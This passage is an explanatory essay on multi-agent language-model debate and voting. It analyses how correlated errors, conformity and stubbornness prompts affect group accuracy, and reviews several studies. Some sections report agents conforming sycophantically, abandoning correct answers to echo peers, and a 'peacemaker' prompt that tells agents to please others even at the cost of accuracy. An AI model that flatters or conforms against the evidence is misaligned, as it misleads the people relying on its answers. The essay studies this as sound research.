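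Copies of a model that answer separately can't influence one another, but they may still get the same questions wrong. Suppose half of the questions are easy, and each copy gets these right 90% of the time. The other half are hard, and each copy gets these right 50% of the time. Each copy is right 70% of the time overall, but a majority vote among three is right 73.6% of the time, compared with 78.4% if each copy had a 70% chance on every question. Adding more copies can't raise this above 75%, because the vote on the hard questions is still right only half the time.

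Giving copies of a model different roles may not make their agreement stronger evidence. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) studies a panel in which a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert judge whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. All three agents run on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Chat and read the same evidence. They may therefore share the model's mistakes, and discussing the claim cannot turn up a source that none of them received.

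### Counting effective voters

Score each of n agents 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let r be the correlation between any two agents' scores. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. If a single score has variance σ², the average of n independent scores has variance σ²/n. With correlation r, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The group's average is therefore as variable as that of

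$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent agents, and this number is the group's effective independent voters. Three agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.5. At that correlation, even a thousand agents count as fewer than two.

To see how correlation affects the evidence an agreement carries, suppose the three agents are still each right 70% of the time but don't always answer independently. With probability r, they all copy one answer, which is right 70% of the time. Otherwise they answer independently. The correlation between any two agents' scores is then r.

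| | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective independent voters | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Majority is right | 78.4% | 74.2% | 70.0% |
| All three agree | 37.0% | 68.5% | 100% |
| All three agree on the wrong answer | 2.7% | 16.4% | 30.0% |
| A unanimous answer is right | 92.7% | 76.1% | 70.0% |

The middle column is the average of the outer two, except in the first and last rows. For the last row, all three agents are right 52.2% of the time at r = 0.5 and agree 68.5% of the time, and dividing the first figure by the second gives 76.1%. (With more than two options, independent agents that are wrong would seldom agree with one another, so their unanimity would be stronger evidence still.)

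Raising r from 0 to 0.5 lowers the vote's accuracy by about four points, which a user might not notice, but wrong unanimity (the share of questions on which all agents give the same incorrect answer) rises sixfold. If the user sends every split vote to a person for checking, this catches seven out of eight wrong majorities when the agents are independent (r = 0), little more than a third at r = 0.5, and none at r = 1.

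The effective number measures dependence and is a poor guide to accuracy, which also depends on how the errors cluster. In the copying example at r = 0.5, a very large group would be right 85% of the time, because half the time its agents answer independently and the majority is almost certainly right. That is better than five independent agents, although the formula gives the group fewer than two effective voters. In the example with easy and hard questions, the correlation is only 0.19, yet the vote is never more than 75% accurate.

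### Why debate may leave average accuracy unchanged

So far, the agents have not exchanged any arguments. Choi and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, letting agents read one another's answers does not change any agent's expected accuracy.

In their model, an agent's belief about a question is a tally with an entry for each option. The agent gives an option with a probability equal to that option's share of the tally. After each round it reads a set of answers, including its own last one, and adds one to the tally for each answer. (In technical terms, the tally holds the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, and adding counts is the correct Bayesian update if every answer is a fresh draw from the distribution the agent is trying to learn.) Let $p_t$ be the share of the correct answer in round t, S the total of the tally before the update, m the number of answers the agent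 reads, and c the number of those that are correct. Then

$$p_t = \frac{S\,p_{t-1} + c}{S + m}.$$

The expected value of c is the sum of the correct-answer shares of the agents whose answers the agent reads. The theorem requires these shares to average $p_{t-1}$, the agent's own share. The expected value of c is then $m\,p_{t-1}$, so the expected value of $p_t$ is $(S\,p_{t-1} + m\,p_{t-1})/(S+m) = p_{t-1}$. This property makes the sequence a martingale.

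For example, suppose three identical agents each start with a tally of 7 for the correct answer and 3 for a wrong one. If all three answer correctly, the tally becomes 10 to 3 and the belief in the correct answer rises from 70% to 76.9%. If all three are wrong, it falls to 53.8%. The rise is smaller than the fall but happens much more often, and the average belief over all possible rounds is exactly 70%.

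The group's vote, however, can get worse even when the average agent's accuracy stays the same. All three agents read the same answers, so their beliefs move together and their later answers become correlated. With the tally of 7 to 3, a vote would be right 78.4% of the time before debate and 78.0% after one round. If the agents start with a tally of 0.7 to 0.3, so that one round of answers almost overwhelms their own belief, the figure after one round drops to 74.5%. In this model, more persuadable agents lose more of the benefit of voting.

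The condition holds if all agents start with the same beliefs and read everyone's answers. It also holds if they read only their own, or if they form separate groups of identical agents that read everyone within the group. It can fail if some agents read more peers than others. Choi and colleagues give the example of three agents in a line, where only the middle one reads both of the others. After a round in which only one end agent was correct, the middle agent's belief is 40% but the beliefs it reads average 38.3%, so its belief will drift slightly downward on average.

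Debate can also change average accuracy if the agents differ. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, and each reads both answers. If their tallies have the same total, their average expected belief stays at 70%, which agrees with an extension of the theorem to mixed groups. If the better agent's tally totals 8 and the other's totals 2, their expected beliefs after one round are 86% and 60%, and the average rises to 73%. If the totals are swapped, the average falls to 67%. Debate therefore improves average accuracy in this model if the agents that are more often right are also harder to move, which some debate methods try to bring about.

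The model's largest simplification is that an agent only counts answers, so a proof counts the same as a guess. Batra and colleagues' experiments showed that real agents respond to the reasoning in a message, so the theorem can't rule out that debate helps when correct reasoning is more persuasive than incorrect reasoning.

### What the voting experiments found

Choi and colleagues compared debate with a vote on the agents' first answers, using five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B on seven sets of questions. For Qwen, single agents averaged 72.1%, the best of nine debate formats 73.8%, and the vote 76.9%. For Llama, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Much of the gap between Qwen's vote and its best debate format came from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and that format scored 76%. On medical and commonsense questions, some debate formats beat Qwen's vote by two to three points.

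Whether voting or debate scores higher can depend on how researchers extract the agents' answers. On grade-school word problems, Qwen agents scored 67.0% by voting and 75.3% by debate with an extraction method from Du and colleagues' earlier work. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to end with their answer in a fixed format and extracted that, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. Some of the advantage that earlier papers reported for debate may therefore have come from programs failing to recognize correct answers.

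The results partly support the theorem. Over five rounds of debate, the Qwen agents' average accuracy changed by about a point or less on four of the seven sets, but it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. On arithmetic, single agents scored 81.4%, but the agents averaged only 54.0% in the first round of debate. A process that leaves expected accuracy unchanged would not produce a drop like that.

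Choi and colleagues ran a more direct test on formal logic. For three rounds with each model, they ran the round five times from the same starting point and averaged the results. The average was always within 2.3 points of the accuracy before the round. The agents in this test read only some of their peers, so the balance seems to hold approximately in at least one case where the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

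### How one good argument can outweigh a majority

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach a more favourable conclusion from a different model. They assume that behind each answer is a way of understanding the task, which they call a latent concept. An agent reads its peers' responses as evidence about which concept θ is correct. Its belief after reading responses $z_1, \dots, z_n$ to task x is

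$$P(\theta \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_n) \propto P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta) \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta).$$

A response now counts according to how much more likely it would be under one concept than under another. Suppose an agent initially considers two concepts equally plausible. It reads one response that is 20 times as likely under the correct concept, perhaps because it contains a derivation that would be hard to produce by mistake, and two responses that are each three times as likely under the wrong concept. The odds are then 20 to 9 in favour of the correct concept. Choi and colleagues' tally would have favoured the wrong concept, because two of the three responses support it.

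Hu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the final answer of a debate is more likely to be correct than a majority vote on the first answers. They assume that the correct concept makes correct answers more likely than any other concept does, that the task is most likely under that concept, and that no agent rules that concept out from the start. They also assume that at least one initial response favours the correct concept over every alternative. This last assumption fails if every copy of a model makes the same mistake about the two circles.

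Hu and colleagues' proof also assumes that responses are independent once the concept is given. They acknowledge that this may fail if agents copy one another or share strong biases. Copying is a particular problem after the first round. If two agents have repeated a third agent's argument, the formula counts the same evidence three times, which strengthens a mistaken argument as much as a sound one.

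The results were mixed. For each of 22 combinations of model and question set, seven copies of the model debated for up to ten rounds. Debate beat the vote in 15 combinations, lost in six and tied in one. Debate's largest lead was 4.1 points, and the vote's was 7.8. Most of the differences were small compared with their standard errors, which were usually between two and four points.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two theorems are compatible and describe different situations. Debate is neutral on average when identical agents merely pool their answers, but when one agent has a response that is clearly more informative than the rest, debate can spread it. This seems a correct reading of the mathematics, but a user who doesn't know the answer often won't know which situation the group is in.

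In Hu and colleagues' data, debate also made the agents' answers strongly correlated. On JudgeBench, a set of questions about which of two responses is better, the number of correct agents varied widely before the debate. By the second round, in most groups, either all seven agents were right or all seven were wrong.

### Shared errors over three and twelve rounds

Batra and colleagues measured this loss of independence by comparing debate with their reflection control, in which agents reconsider alone. Their three open models each have about 8 to 10 billion parameters. The comparisons below include only questions that have a known, non-numerical answer and for which a program could read every agent's first and last answers. Unreadable answers were most common in the first round, so including them would have made the initial vote look worse than it was.

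| Difference after three rounds of debate | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, compared with the first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points (inconclusive) | +1.2 points |
| Wrong unanimity, compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |

How debate compared with reflection in accuracy depended on the model. Llama was clearly more accurate with debate, but partly because reflecting alone had made it less accurate. The difference was inconclusive for Qwen and Gemma. The rise in unanimous wrong answers was more consistent.

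The researchers then ran twelve rounds on 600 of the questions. They estimated the correlation from how often agents were right or wrong together on questions where the three first answers were not all the same. After twelve rounds, the debating groups had 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters, which corresponds to a correlation between 0.90 and 0.97. The groups that only reflected had 1.70 to 2.10, a correlation between 0.21 and 0.38. By then, 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the reflecting groups.

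When the first answers were split two to one and the group was unanimous after three rounds, it ended on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. This was also the most common way for a group to become unanimous on a wrong answer. The third agent's agreement therefore often added no separate reason to believe the answer. These results come from three small models and one debate format, and larger models may behave differently.

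### Are correlated agents less accurate?

A group with one effective voter can still be more accurate than one agent. Suppose three independent agents are each right 70% of the time, and their discussion always ends in agreement. If they adopt the answer of a randomly chosen agent, the group is right 70% of the time. If they adopt the majority's answer, it is right 78.4% of the time. If a correct agent can always convince the others, it is right 97.3% of the time, because it fails only if all three start out wrong.

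In each case the agents end up perfectly correlated, so the formula gives one effective voter. This means another vote would correct nothing, but the formula doesn't measure how much the discussion has already corrected. Good arguments correlate agents as much as copying does. When the correct agent always prevails, unanimity is even stronger evidence than it was among independent agents, whose unanimous answers were right 92.7% of the time.

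Batra and colleagues' groups seem closest to those that adopt the majority's answer, because the initial majority often prevailed and accuracy changed little. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, group votes were equally accurate whether agents read their peers' reasoning or reconsidered alone, which also gives no sign that correct agents generally persuade the others.

In some experiments, correlation did make the vote less accurate. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of a model answer two sets of difficult questions over three rounds. GSM-Hard contains grade-school word problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains multiple-choice questions in subjects such as college physics and formal logic. In one condition, each agent read the responses of all nine peers. In another, each corrected its own answer in isolation. Both conditions ended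 in a vote, and the table gives the accuracy of the average agent and of the vote after the third round.

| | Average agent, debate | Average agent, self-correction | Vote, debate | Vote, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 56.1% | 54.0% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 59.9% | 62.2% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 36.9% | 32.2% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
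| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 43.8% | 42.4% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

In three of the four rows, the average agent was more accurate after debate than after self-correction, but the vote was less accurate. Voting added 0.8 to 2.7 points to the average agent's accuracy after debate, and 4.5 to 8.8 points after self-correction. The agents that had worked alone still made different mistakes, so voting could correct more of them. The differences between the votes were not statistically significant for Llama, which answered only 100 questions from each set, compared with Qwen's 1,017 on GSM-Hard.

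Debate also left fewer problems with a correct answer to choose from than self-correction did. On GSM-Hard, at least one Qwen agent was right on 39.7% of the problems in the first round. By the third round, this had risen to 64.5% with debate and 70.3% with self-correction. The debates used 3.4 times as many tokens.

A further control suggests that the peers' arguments did little for Qwen. Bertalanič and Fortuna replaced the peers' reasoning with reasoning about unrelated problems. The vote's accuracy on GSM-Hard then reached 63.2%, significantly higher than with debate. The unrelated texts may have helped by showing useful calculations, and debate may have suffered because the researchers cut each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens. Still, unrelated reasoning should not have worked better if the peers' arguments had been very useful.

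A third model, Ministral-3-8B, had the most dramatic result, scoring 20.7% with debate and 48.3% with self-correction on GSM-Hard. This result is also the least trustworthy, because truncated answers may explain much of debate's low score. Ministral wrote longer responses during debate, and the limit on GSM-Hard was 350 tokens. Under the same limit on MMLU-Hard, 82.2% of its answers were invalid. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, debate reached 62.0% on MMLU-Hard and self-correction reached 65.3%.

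Agreement after a discussion can still be evidence that a conclusion is correct if each agent has checked the argument for itself. Suppose a mistaken agent presents its argument to three others, who each have a 60% chance of noticing the error. If their chances are independent, all three will miss it only 6.4% of the time, so acceptance by all three is real evidence that an argument is sound. If they are copies that always miss the same errors, all three will miss it 40% of the time. Agents that tend to miss the same errors can therefore agree legitimately, because each found the argument convincing, but provide little more confirmation than one of them would alone.

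Once agents discuss a question until they all agree, disagreement can no longer serve as a warning. In the example of three independent agents, seven out of eight wrong majorities come with a dissenting vote. If the agents then all adopt the majority's answer, the group is wrong just as often, but no dissent remains to warn of an error. The agents' stated confidence may not be a good substitute. After debate on MMLU-Hard, Qwen agents that were right reported only 1.4 points more confidence, on a 100-point scale, than agents that were wrong. After self-correction, the gap was 4.2 points. The answers the agents gave before reading one another's would still show where they had disagreed, if those answers were saved.

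## What stubbornness does to accuracy

Making agents harder to persuade can preserve the differences between them. Whether this makes a group more accurate depends on how many correct answers it protects and how many corrections it prevents.

### Counting gains and losses

As before, an exchange corrects wrong agents at rate b and misleads correct ones at rate h. If a share p of the agents start out correct, individual accuracy changes by (1 − p)b − ph, so the exchange raises it only if b/h exceeds p/(1 − p). If half the agents are correct, b only has to exceed h. At p = 0.75, three agents are correct for every one that is wrong, so b must exceed 3h, and at p = 0.9 it must exceed 9h. The more accurate the agents are at the start, the better they must be at telling correct answers from wrong ones for the exchange to help.

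The rates of conformity in Hao and colleagues' experiment show how much p matters. Of the agents that kept their answer when they reconsidered alone, 1,466 were correct and 1,811 were wrong. After seeing their peers' answers, 20.1% of the correct agents adopted a wrong answer, and 19.3% of the wrong agents adopted the correct one. Although h was slightly higher than b, these changes raised accuracy by 1.6 points because more of the agents started out wrong. At p = 0.75, the same rates would lower accuracy by about 10 points. In practice the rates would change too, since agents in such a group would have correct peers more often.

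If an instruction to stand firm multiplies both rates by the same factor s, between 0 and 1, the change in accuracy becomes s[(1 − p)b − ph], which has the same sign but is smaller in magnitude. With p = 0.75, b = 40% and h = 10%, the exchange raises accuracy by 2.5 points, and halving both rates reduces this gain to 1.25. If h is 20% instead, the exchange lowers accuracy by 5 points, and halving both rates reduces the loss to 2.5. When the exchange lowers accuracy, this kind of stubbornness reduces the loss, but skipping the exchange would avoid it entirely.

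The same is true over several rounds. If b and h stayed constant, accuracy would settle at b/(b + h), where gains and losses balance, whatever the agents' initial accuracy. For b = 40% and h = 10%, this is 80%. Halving both rates only slows the group's approach to that level. To raise the level, an instruction has to reduce h by a larger proportion than b.

A group's vote can also become less accurate while individual accuracy rises. Suppose five agents answer ten questions, and some then change their answers. On five questions, four agents are already right and the fifth joins them. On another, one agent switches from the right answer to a wrong one, giving the wrong answer a majority. Nothing changes on the other four. Individual accuracy rises by eight percentage points, but the vote's accuracy falls by ten, so the vote would have been more accurate if the agents had been too stubborn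 to change their answers.

### Telling agents how often to agree

Language models change their opinions more easily than people do. Flamino, Modi and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans*, had students and agents debate which diet best combines nutrition with concern for the climate. The odds that an agent changed its opinion after a conversation were 6.1 times those for a person, even though some agents had stubborn personas. But the question has no correct answer, so we can't tell whether the agents changed their opinions too often.

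Smit and colleagues tried to control how persuadable agents were on questions with correct answers. They added a sentence to the prompt, "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time", and varied X from 0 to 100. Higher values of X made agents agree more in the first round, even though an agent answering a single question can't agree with its peer 90% of the time. The experiments used GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, and are now mainly of historical interest.

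On 376 questions from the US medical licensing exam, adjusting X improved the affirmative-negative design by about 15% and Society of Minds by about 5%. It had hardly any effect on a third debate system, ChatEval. Smit and colleagues then set X to 90 for the affirmative-negative design and tested it on MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical questions. The design went from the least accurate method they had tested to the most accurate. This test was not entirely independent, because MedQA includes the 376 questions they had used to find that setting.

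Much of this gain probably came from removing errors that forced disagreement had caused, since an opponent told to agree 90% of the time contradicts a correct peer less often. The result shows that forced disagreement lowered accuracy on these questions, but not that agents in general should agree more.

The pattern reversed on 50 counter-intuitive arithmetic questions from the same collection as the puzzle about the two circles, and the design did better when the opponent disagreed strongly. Smit and colleagues suggest that this is because the tempting answer is wrong, so an opponent that rejects it is more likely to be right. The format may also have helped, because they had added two suggested answers to each question, and an opponent that rejects the wrong one must choose the correct one. On MedQA, which has four options, an opponent that rejects a wrong answer still has two other wrong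 answers to choose from. With only 50 questions, the standard error of each accuracy figure is about seven points, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size.

Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. It measured each system's accuracy on one question set, using settings chosen on other sets of the same kind. On medical questions, the affirmative-negative design was the only system that did worse than a single agent. On the non-medical sets, it and self-consistency were the only systems that did better than a single agent.

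The agreement level that worked for GPT-3.5 on medical questions also worked for GPT-4, but not for Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. To find out how agreeable the agents should be, a user would therefore need to test them on questions with known answers, similar to the ones the group will face.

### From troublemaker to peacemaker

Yao and colleagues studied agreeableness in more detail with two newer models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Groups of two or three agents debated for five rounds on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday situations, and on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. In the groups with a judge, another copy of Qwen read the debate and chose one of the agents' answers. The table shows some of the results for agents given no instruction about agreeableness.

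| Group and questions | Best single agent | Debate without a judge | Debate with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 85.50% | 83.62% | 86.65% |
| Qwen and Llama, CommonsenseQA | 85.50% | 81.00% | 86.49% |
| Two Qwen and one Llama, CommonsenseQA | 85.50% | 85.91% | 86.65% |
| Two Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 66.46% | 66.60% | 71.10% |
| Qwen and Llama, MMLU-Pro | 66.46% | 65.80% | 72.30% |
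| Two Qwen and one Llama, MMLU-Pro | 66.46% | 73.00% | 74.20% |

Pairs without a judge did only as well as a single agent or worse, partly because a pair that still disagrees after the last round has no majority. A judge or a third agent can break the tie.

Yao and colleagues measure how debates fail with the disagreement collapse rate. They count only questions on which the agents disagree at first and at least one of them is right, and the rate is the share of these on which the group does not end up unanimously agreeing on the correct answer. For pairs without a judge, it was between 80% and 86% on CommonsenseQA.

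The name "collapse rate" is misleading, because the rate also counts disagreements that persist. Suppose that on each of a hundred questions, one agent in a pair is right and the other is wrong. If neither agent changes its answer, the collapse rate is 100%. If the two always adopt the answer of one agent chosen at random, the rate is 50%. The stubborn pair looks twice as bad, but a user can still find the correct answer to all hundred questions in its transcript, whereas the copying pair has discarded the correct answer to fifty.

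With a judge, the group always gives one answer, so the rate is how often that answer is wrong on questions that initially divided the debaters. In the two-agent groups, it was between 35.5% and 45.8%. Choosing at random between one correct and one wrong answer would give 50%, so the judge was only moderately good at recognizing the correct answer. Pairs without a judge had rates of 80% or more, but they could fail just by continuing to disagree, so the judge shouldn't get credit for the whole difference.

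Yao and colleagues then gave each debater one of their eight graded prompts. The level 1 prompt, the troublemaker, tells the agent to prioritize accuracy and honesty even if this means disagreeing. The level 5 prompt tells it to look for common ground. The level 8 prompt, the peacemaker, tells it that its main goal is to please the other agents, even if that makes its answers less accurate. Because the scale runs from an ordinary request for accuracy to open flattery, and none of the prompts tells an agent to resist a good argument, the experiment measures the harm from flattery much better than the harm from stubbornness.

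The researchers tried every pairing of the eight levels and a version without such a prompt. This gave 45 settings for a pair running on one model and 81 for a pair running on two. The results on CommonsenseQA follow.

| Pair | Worst setting | No instruction | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 81.98% | 83.62% | 83.87% |
| Qwen and Llama | 78.95% | 81.00% | 82.06% |

The worst setting for the Qwen pair was two peacemakers, and the best for the mixed pair was two troublemakers. Compared with no instruction, the worst settings lowered accuracy by about two points, while the best raised it by a quarter of a point in one pair and one point in the other. Even the best settings scored below a single Qwen agent, which reached 85.50%. The choice of prompts mattered more on MMLU-Pro, where the mixed pair's best and worst settings differed by 5.9 points.

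Yao and colleagues picked the best settings on the same questions they used to report accuracy, which makes those settings look better than they are. If 45 runs of a single setting varied with a standard deviation of just 0.43 points, the best and worst would typically be 1.9 points apart, which is the range they found for the Qwen pair. The poor result for two peacemakers is more credible, because accuracy generally declined as the agents became more agreeable.

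They nevertheless recommend combining peacemakers with troublemakers because many of the best settings were mixed. For example, the best group of one Llama and two Qwen agents had a peacemaker among troublemakers. But only nine of the 81 settings for the mixed pair give both agents the same level, so a setting that won by luck would probably also be mixed. On CommonsenseQA, that pair did best without a peacemaker.

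As further evidence that flattery causes the failures, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate how far each agent merely echoed its peers. Across the CommonsenseQA groups, this rating correlated strongly (0.90) with how often agents abandoned correct answers. Some of the correlation may come from the method, because the rater could see when an agent had switched to a peer's answer, and its instructions described switching without independent reasoning as a sign of flattery. The ratings were lowest in the first round and rose later, and the researchers suggest stopping after two or three rounds.

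Changing the judge's prompt on a similar eight-level scale made little difference. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy stayed around 86% to 87% in the groups with both models. One possible reason is that a judge can't please two debaters who give different answers, so an instruction to be agreeable doesn't favour either of them.

### Making only some agents more stubborn

If general stubbornness prevents corrections as well as errors, an alternative is to apply it only to the agents most at risk of being misled. Hao and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o by asking selected agents to re-evaluate the question independently and to change their answer only if they could give a concrete reason why it was wrong and the alternative was better.

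The researchers selected agents by estimating how likely each was to adopt a peer's answer, using information available before the exchange, such as the agent's confidence and how many peers shared its answer. Given one agent that adopted a peer's answer and one that did not, the estimate ranked the first as more likely to do so 80% of the time. Predicting harmful adoption specifically was much harder, and this figure fell to 66%.

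They gave the instruction to the 20% of agents most likely to follow their peers and, for comparison, to a random 20%. The table shows the effects within each group, in percentage points.

| Change caused by the instruction | Most likely followers | Random agents |
|---|---|---|
| Moves from correct to wrong | −1.44 | −0.67 |
| Moves from wrong to correct | −2.12 | −1.54 |
| Moves from one wrong answer to another | −5.48 | −1.44 |
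| Accuracy | −0.77 | −1.06 |

The instruction had its largest effect on switches from one wrong answer to another, which don't change accuracy. Among the likely followers, it also prevented slightly more corrections than errors. The 95% confidence interval for their change in accuracy runs from a loss of 3.46 points to a gain of 2.02, so the experiment doesn't show whether the instruction helped or hurt their accuracy.

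The same instruction worked well when Hao and colleagues used the correct answers to decide which agents should receive it. They gave it to the 294 agents most likely to be misled, chosen from those that had started out correct and had kept their answer when they reconsidered alone. The share that adopted a peer's wrong answer fell from 52.72% to 39.12%, and accuracy rose from 42.52% to 57.14%. In this group p = 1, so no agent has an error to correct and any change of answer lowers accuracy. A user couldn't select agents this way without already knowing which were correct, and then wouldn't need a debate.

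Stubbornness also prevents few errors on questions where a model is already sure of the correct answer. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues took 14,055 cases that both GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had answered correctly, then showed each model the answers of four peers, one correct and three sharing the same wrong answer. GPT-4o gave up its answer in 5.05% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 2.91%. Agents change their answers more often on questions where copies of the same model disagree. Only about 37% of GPT-4o's first answers to those questions were right, so an exchange helps there as long as b is more than about 0.6h. An instruction to stand firm therefore has the most effect on questions where many agents could gain by changing their answers.

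### When a minority is right

The most important question in a vote is whether a correct minority can win over members of a wrong majority. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) studied this with logic puzzles. Each player is a knight, who always tells the truth; a knave, who always lies; or a spy, who may do either. The agents have to work out everyone's role from the players' statements about one another.

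Each agent first assigned a role to every player. The agents then discussed the players one at a time and could revise their assignments after each discussion. Finally, they voted on each player's role. Most teams had three agents, often running on different models.

Teams completely solved 17.33% of the four-player puzzles before the debate and 69.33% after it. For eight-player puzzles, the share rose from 3.33% to 36.00%. These gains are far larger than those in the experiments with multiple-choice questions. One reason may be that many first answers were wrong, which left more to correct. Individual agents had initially solved only 35.33% of the four-player puzzles. Some of the gain may also come from working through the puzzle again one player at a time, which an agent could do without peers.

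Agents that began a discussion in a correct majority ended it with the correct answer in over 97% of cases. Agents that began in a wrong majority corrected themselves much less often, with rates of 34.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5 mini and as low as 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Wu and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of move contributed to final accuracy. Moves from a wrong majority to the correct answer were fairly rare but contributed the most, particularly in larger puzzles. This is partly because the team votes, so such a move can change the team's answer, while joining a correct majority can't.

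Suppose two agents think that Rachel is a knave and the third correctly thinks that she is a knight. The vote will be correct only if the third agent stands firm and at least one of the others gives way. An instruction that makes all three more stubborn helps the third agent stand firm but also makes the others less likely to give way. An instruction that makes them all more persuadable has the opposite effects.

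Initial disagreement also appeared to help. In puzzles where the first answers had no clear majority, the teams assigned about 8.5 percentage points more of the roles correctly, after the researchers adjusted for initial accuracy and other factors. The researchers didn't create this disagreement, so other differences between the puzzles could explain the result. The strength of the models mattered more than the form of the debate. When all three agents were weak, extra rounds, a different order of discussion, or showing the agents one another's confidence made almost no difference.

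The researchers also had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rate the soundness of the agents' arguments. Agents that followed highly rated arguments reached the correct answer more than 90% of the time. For agents that did not, the rate was usually below 55%. But a capable rater will tend to give high ratings to arguments for the correct answer, so an agent that follows those arguments is bound to do well. The result is consistent with sound reasoning being persuasive, but it can't show how well the agents recognized sound reasoning.

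### Telling agents not to conform

*Free-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) combines an instruction against conformity with a different way of choosing the group's answer. The prompt describes a setting where some of the other agents may be adversaries. It instructs each agent to look for flaws in its peers' reasoning and to keep its own answer unless there is a clear sign that the answer is wrong.

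They describe an agent's choice with a formula. The probability that it gives answer r is

$$P(r) \propto P_{\text{in}}(r)\,e^{\beta S(r)},$$

where $P_{\text{in}}(r)$ is the probability from its own reasoning, S(r) measures how well r matches what its peers wrote, and β is the strength of conformity. They assume that β is normally positive and that a prompt for critical reasoning can make it negative.

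An agent relies only on its own reasoning when β = 0. A negative β pushes it away from its peers' answers, although Cui and colleagues describe this as moving the agent back towards its own reasoning. Suppose there are two possible answers and the agent's own reasoning gives the correct one a probability of 60%. Let S(r) be the number of peers who gave answer r, and suppose all three peers are correct. The probability that the agent answers correctly is 87% with β = 0.5, 60% with β = 0, and 25% with β = −0.5, because a negative β makes the agent avoid popular answers. The researchers expect their prompt to also improve the agent's own reasoning by making it examine its peers' arguments, which could offset some of the loss.

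Their method also replaces the final vote with a score. An answer earns points when an agent gives it at the start, and when an agent keeps it or switches to it after an exchange. It loses points when an agent abandons it. The points shrink with each round, so keeping an answer after one exchange earns half as much as giving it at the start. Answers that the agents gave independently therefore still influence the result, even if most agents later abandon them.

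Cui and colleagues tested each part alone and both together on eight sets of questions in mathematics, logic and cryptography, with one round of debate. The table shows average accuracy.

| | Majority vote | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate prompt | 54.06% | 61.41% |
| Prompt against conformity | 55.73% | 64.43% |

The prompt against conformity added 1.7 points with a vote and 3.0 points with the score. Replacing the vote with the score added 7.4 points with the ordinary prompt and 8.7 with the prompt against conformity. Most of the improvement came from using the agents' earlier answers rather than from making the agents more stubborn. Some of the gain from the score may come from breaking ties. Most groups had four agents, so two answers could have equal support, and a vote would then have to choose between them arbitrarily. The comparison also lacks a plain vote on the first answers,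 which would show whether the debate contributed anything.

On the logic and knowledge questions, the score worked better with the ordinary prompt than with the prompt against conformity. Cui and colleagues explain that when models lack the relevant knowledge, the prompt against conformity makes them switch ideas more or less at random. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the weaker models became rigid and failed to adopt correct reasoning, and the method did about as well as ordinary debate. Cui and colleagues conclude that whether to encourage or discourage conformity should depend on the task.

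### Assigned and sincere dissent

An agent may disagree because it has reached a different answer or because its role requires it to. At level 1 of Yao and colleagues' scale, an agent should disagree only if it thinks its peer is wrong. The negative debater in Liang and colleagues' design has to object to the first answer even if it thinks that answer is right.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compares sincere dissenters in human groups with devil's advocates, who argue against a view because someone has asked them to. The other members knew the devil's advocate's real opinion in some conditions but not in others. According to Ozan Varol's summary of this research (2018), only sincere dissent increased the number and quality of the groups' solutions, and groups with a devil's advocate did about as well as groups with no dissenter.

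Sincere dissent and assigned dissent can have different effects even when the arguments are the same. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants read other people's views on how much compensation to award in a case. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the sum should be low. A third either agreed too or argued for a high sum, either from conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The experimenters wrote all the arguments in advance and used the same wording for both kinds of dissenter. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view.

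In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that someone who really believes something different stimulates other people's thinking, but that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that a single challenger, even a wrong one, makes it easier for others to depart from a unanimous majority.

This may not carry over to language models. The people in these experiments reacted to what they knew about the speaker. An agent usually receives only the text of an objection, with no information about whether another agent's prompt required it. The human studies also measured thoughts and proposed solutions, not whether a group found the one correct answer.

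An objection's value as evidence depends on whether the agent believes it or was assigned to make it. Suppose a question has two possible answers and two agents are each right 70% of the time, independently of each other. If the second agent objects to the first's answer because it reached the other one, the probability that the first is right falls from 70% to 50%, even before anyone reads the objection's argument. If the second would have objected to any answer, the probability stays at 70% unless its argument turns out to be good.

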